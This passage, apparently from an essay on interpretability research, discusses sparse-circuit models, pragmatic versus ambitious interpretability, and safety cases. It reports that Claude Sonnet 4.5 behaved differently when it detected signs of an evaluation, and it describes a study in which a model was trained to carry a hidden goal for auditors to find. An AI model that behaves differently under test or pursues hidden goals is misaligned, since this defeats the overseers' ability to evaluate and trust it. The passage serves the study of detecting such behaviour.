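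Gao's team trains models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In these models, the team can explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with roughly half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a single head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels). The team also replaces all activations outside the circuit with their averages over the model's general training text, a harder test than using averages over the task's prompts.

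A network trained to have few connections may come closer than GPT-2 small to having boundaries of its own. That would make realism more plausible for such networks, but not for those already deployed. *Weight Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* says that these models are extremely expensive and will probably never be a direct way to train the most advanced systems. The stated hope is instead to build a moderately capable model that people can understand completely.

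One reader replied to Gao that even a complete answer to a single question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This is the problem with absence claims again, and the reader thinks self-repair and negative heads make it a practical obstacle as well as a theoretical one. Gao could respond that his team's sparse models may have less hidden structure to rule out, which seems plausible but needs testing.

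Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once shared much of Gao's ambition. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that he no longer saw a realistic way to understand models well enough for the "robust guarantees" some people want. His team now advocates "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers test their ideas on measurable tasks that stand in for a safety problem, and try simple methods such as prompting before they develop complex ones.

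Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presents Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. The model behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation, which made its safety tests harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe how the researchers found a direction related to this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. The researchers did not need to know the whole mechanism or its boundary. They relied on what this report calls a removal claim, which depended on whether the awareness fell in the tests they ran.

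A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could use such a result to support the claim that good behaviour in the tests didn't depend on the model recognising them. The safety case would need further evidence to show that the model had no other way of recognising a test.

Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic interpretability to people who want safety measures soon, and ambitious interpretability to those who want to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term. This matches the division between the four kinds of claim fairly well. They also note that the results of ambitious research still come mainly from small, controlled settings, so it is weakest in larger, less controlled ones, where its guarantees would matter most.

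Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a goal between these two in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model, and compared the ideal method to a brain scan. Detecting most problems is a weaker aim than proving there are none. It requires knowing how often the scan misses a problem, but not having a complete list of circuits.

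Researchers can estimate how reliably a method finds problems by planting some. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Suppose a method finds 80 per cent of planted goals and never raises a false alarm, and we initially give a new model a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2 per cent. Someone could accept this result without taking a position on where circuits end. But the calculation depends on planted goals being about as easy to find as ones that arise naturally, and a naturally arising goal might be spread over the network in a way that no planted one was.
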